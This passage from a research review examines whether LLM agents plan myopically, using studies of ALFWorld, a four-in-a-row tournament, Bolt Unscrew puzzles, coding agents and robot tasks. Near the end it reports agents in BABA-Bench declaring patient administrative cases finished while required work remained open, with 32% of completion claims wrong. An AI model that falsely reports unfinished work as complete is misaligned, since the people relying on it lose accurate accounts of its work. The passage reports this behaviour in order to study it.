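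The experiment also does not show whether language models are greedy by nature, because the designers instructed the single-step agent to choose the highest local score. Wang and colleagues equate ordinary reasoning with this rule, but a model that reasons freely could in principle compare several futures before choosing.

### What remained under FLARE, and what training can do

On ComplexWebQuestions, FLARE raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B from 46.9% to 58.1%, nearly matching the 58.2% that the much larger GPT-4o achieved with single-step choice in the same agent design.

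Wang and colleagues read 50 failed runs for each method and dataset. Under single-step choice and beam search, most failures began with an early step that looked good but ruined the route. FLARE's remaining failures came mostly from poor exploration and bad decisions about when to stop, with the agent going round in loops or giving up before it had a complete answer. However, these problems would make up a larger share of failures once the other kinds became rarer, even if FLARE had no effect on how often the agent looped or stopped early.

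A looping agent that hasn't found the answer has no gain to postpone. Stopping early with an incomplete answer doesn't count as taking a gain too soon, because an incomplete answer isn't a real gain.

Wang and colleagues then tried the planner in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which some sensible-looking actions make the goal unreachable. A standard prompted agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but ran no explicit tree search, succeeded in 77.4%, which is less than one task behind FLARE in a test of 200 tasks.

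This weakens any claim that trained agents must be greedy. Training can apparently produce the same success rate as searching when choosing an action, and Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial look-ahead. But they don't report how often it fell into traps. Knowing where household objects usually are also helps in ALFWorld, so the trained agent may have succeeded partly by guessing better where to look.

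### How far reasoning models look ahead in a board game

Board games make it easier to check whether a model uses the future moves it writes about. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* describes a four-in-a-row tournament between 27 language models. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Full written reasoning was available for 14 of the models, in 9,696 records. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each record into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

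The models' deepest lines averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 ply, with a mean of 1.78. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 ply for human players of the same game. The comparison is rough because that research inferred human depth from the moves people played, while the model figures count only what the models wrote down.

The researchers then tested which parts of the tree predicted the model's move. One rule passed values back from the deepest positions by minimax, and another scored only the position right after the model's own move. On turns where the rules disagreed and one of them predicted the move, the shallow rule was right 1,236 times and the minimax rule 512 times. The weight the researchers fitted for the deeper positions was near zero for every model.

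Correlations like these can't show what caused a move, so the researchers also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences brought the rates down to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

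This is strong evidence that the deeper text was unnecessary once the shallow text was there, but weaker evidence that the deeper analysis never mattered. That is because a paragraph about the first move might already contain a verdict, such as "this wins", that the model reached by looking further ahead.

If these models do ignore the deeper positions they write out, they fail differently from Berliner's program, which acted on the values it found at its horizon. Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B, which won more games at a higher effort setting. Across models, however, success correlated with considering more first moves rather than longer lines. The researchers suggest that ignoring distant positions could be sensible if the model often predicts them wrongly.

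Shallow search doesn't explain every blunder. *ChessArena* (2025) gives a position in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed a checkmate in one move, which is within the horizon of any planner that looks ahead at all.

### Do the results carry over to the models of 2026?

LLaMA 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and the strongest models in the four-in-a-row tournament date from 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the trap experiments on the leading models of late 2026. The closest test is *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents played six puzzle games by looking at a screen and clicking or dragging. GPT-6-Astra completed 15 of the 16 sets of levels, so the newest models can carry out long tasks of this kind.

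The set it failed came from Bolt Unscrew, a game in which screws hold up boards and the player frees the boards by moving screws to empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole, and once no holes are left, the level is lost without any notice to the player.

Zhang and colleagues examined the failures mainly with GPT-5.6-Sol. In one hard level, the agent and a correct solution both removed four boards in three moves and kept two holes free. The solution's next move freed three more boards and opened another hole. The agent instead filled its remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It did this in 10 of 12 attempts. Across all the retries, when agents had one free hole left, about three-quarters of their moves filled it and ended the level.

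Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge moves by visible progress and neglect the options those moves leave open. This resembles Berliner's positive effect, except that the fatal moves freed no boards, so the agent didn't take a real gain too early. In 28 of 55 fatal moves, it had predicted that a board would come off. A longer horizon alone wouldn't fix these wrong predictions about the next step. The other 27 look more like missed consequences.

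When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a card explaining each game, the share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%.

The human player made similar mistakes but learned from them faster. In one level, both the human and GPT-6-Astra began by filling all four free holes without removing a board. The human changed the opening, removed 12 boards on the second attempt and finished on the third. GPT-6-Astra, which could write and run code in this test, reached the same dead end in each of its first five attempts and finished on the eighth. This comparison covers one level and one human player, so it is only an illustration.

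Other evidence for a short horizon is less specific. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that as simulated physical tasks grew longer, success rates fell from 93% to 7% for GPT-5 variants and from 96% to 4% for Claude 4. But agents that aren't myopic also fail more often on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct mistakes completes about 60% of ten-step tasks and 13% of forty-step tasks.

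Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, offer a better way to find the point where an agent's run goes wrong. They restarted a coding agent many times from points along each of 47 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. The largest fall in its chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run, often before the agent had edited any code.

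These results support Wang and colleagues' claim that agents often lose a task early, but not their claim that one opening choice decides it. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The step with the largest loss was usually a harmless-looking one, such as reading a file, where the agent misdiagnosed the bug. An agent that has misunderstood the bug may look many steps ahead and still work towards the wrong repair.

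### Do agents postpone a failure that is already certain?

To show the negative horizon effect, an agent would have to detect a loss it can't avoid, give something up to delay it, and end up worse off. Some agents keep working on tasks they have already lost, but none of these experiments shows an agent meeting all three conditions.

The closest case comes from the game Bolt Unscrew, in which Zhang and colleagues set up 24 boards that were certain to be lost without a restart and let GPT-5.6-Sol continue. Because the board was stuck, the game rejected every move. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent attributed the rejections to a missed click and tried other targets. It recovered in only 8 of the 24 runs. When it was told truthfully that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23.

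The agent therefore wasn't trying to escape a loss it had detected. A single true sentence changed its behaviour, whereas Berliner's program kept making diversions because its search had found the loss. The rejected moves also delayed nothing, although they used some of the hour allowed for the task. The agent could have avoided the overall failure, since it could restart at any time. In another game, Nut and Bolt, no model recovered even when told that the board was lost. That result is harder to explain by a mistaken belief about clicks.

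Restarting didn't improve the agents' plans. Of 45 Bolt Unscrew runs that recovered after a hint, 34 reached another dead end. In a separate test of memory, 79% of retries ended in the same dead end as before. The agents had written 24 summaries of what went wrong, and in every one they blamed their clicking or something they hadn't observed, not the lack of free holes.

*LEAF* (2026) reports the same kind of repetition in agents that control robots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When an object visibly fell or buckled, the agents made the same choice again in roughly 90% of later attempts. New agents given the hidden cause succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs. The robots could do the task, so the agents kept failing because they had not worked out what had gone wrong.

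An even simpler cause of repetition is that having a call written in its record of the task can make a model more likely to write that call again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) looked at small models that had just made a failed tool call. Out of four possible calls, the probability of making the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the failure appeared in the record. This repetition could look like stalling to an observer.

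The coding experiments show more directly how long agents continue after a loss. Shen and colleagues looked for a point of no return, after which they were 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%. This point came a median of six steps after the largest fall. In a 60-step run with its largest fall at step 17, that median delay would put the point of no return at step 23, and the agent would spend more than half of the run on a task it was very likely to fail.

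However, a coding agent with no penalty for extra steps loses nothing by continuing, and a small chance of success is better than none. Continuing therefore differs from making a sacrifice to delay failure. The agent does lose something if it could start over instead. For 30 of the failed runs, Shen and colleagues restarted the task at a point where their measurements indicated that restarting was better. The fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But the agent had no such measurements, and probably didn't know that it was likely to fail.

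*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Agents take longer and fail more often on harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that they prolong failing runs.

Another possible reason for carrying on is the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already invested in it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no such effect in gpt-oss-120B. Mentioning a past investment changed its choices by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models recommended continuing failing projects. In these tests the models only judged a described project, so the results don't show an agent hiding a future loss from itself by making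 a diversion.

Agents can also put off a gain. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of web agents from the last state they shared. In a "delayed commit", the successful agent finished the task at that point while the failing one carried on. If the failing agent already had what it needed to finish, this is the nearest equivalent to a postponed gain. In a "premature commit", the failing agent finished while the successful one gathered more evidence. This resembles the positive effect, except that a wrong answer isn't a smaller version of the right one.

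How long an agent persists also depends heavily on the model. In the robot puzzles of *RoboARC* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and two other models used up their budget in 82% to 94% of failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and two others did so in 1% to 14% of theirs, and gave up in more than half. The number of runs in which agents got stuck on one step differed much less between models, so similar difficulties led some models to continue and others to stop.

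In some tasks, stopping too soon is the more common problem. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which has agents handle long administrative cases for patients, counted 1,053 incomplete runs. In 71% of them, the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and only 219 runs reached the action limit. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% were wrong.
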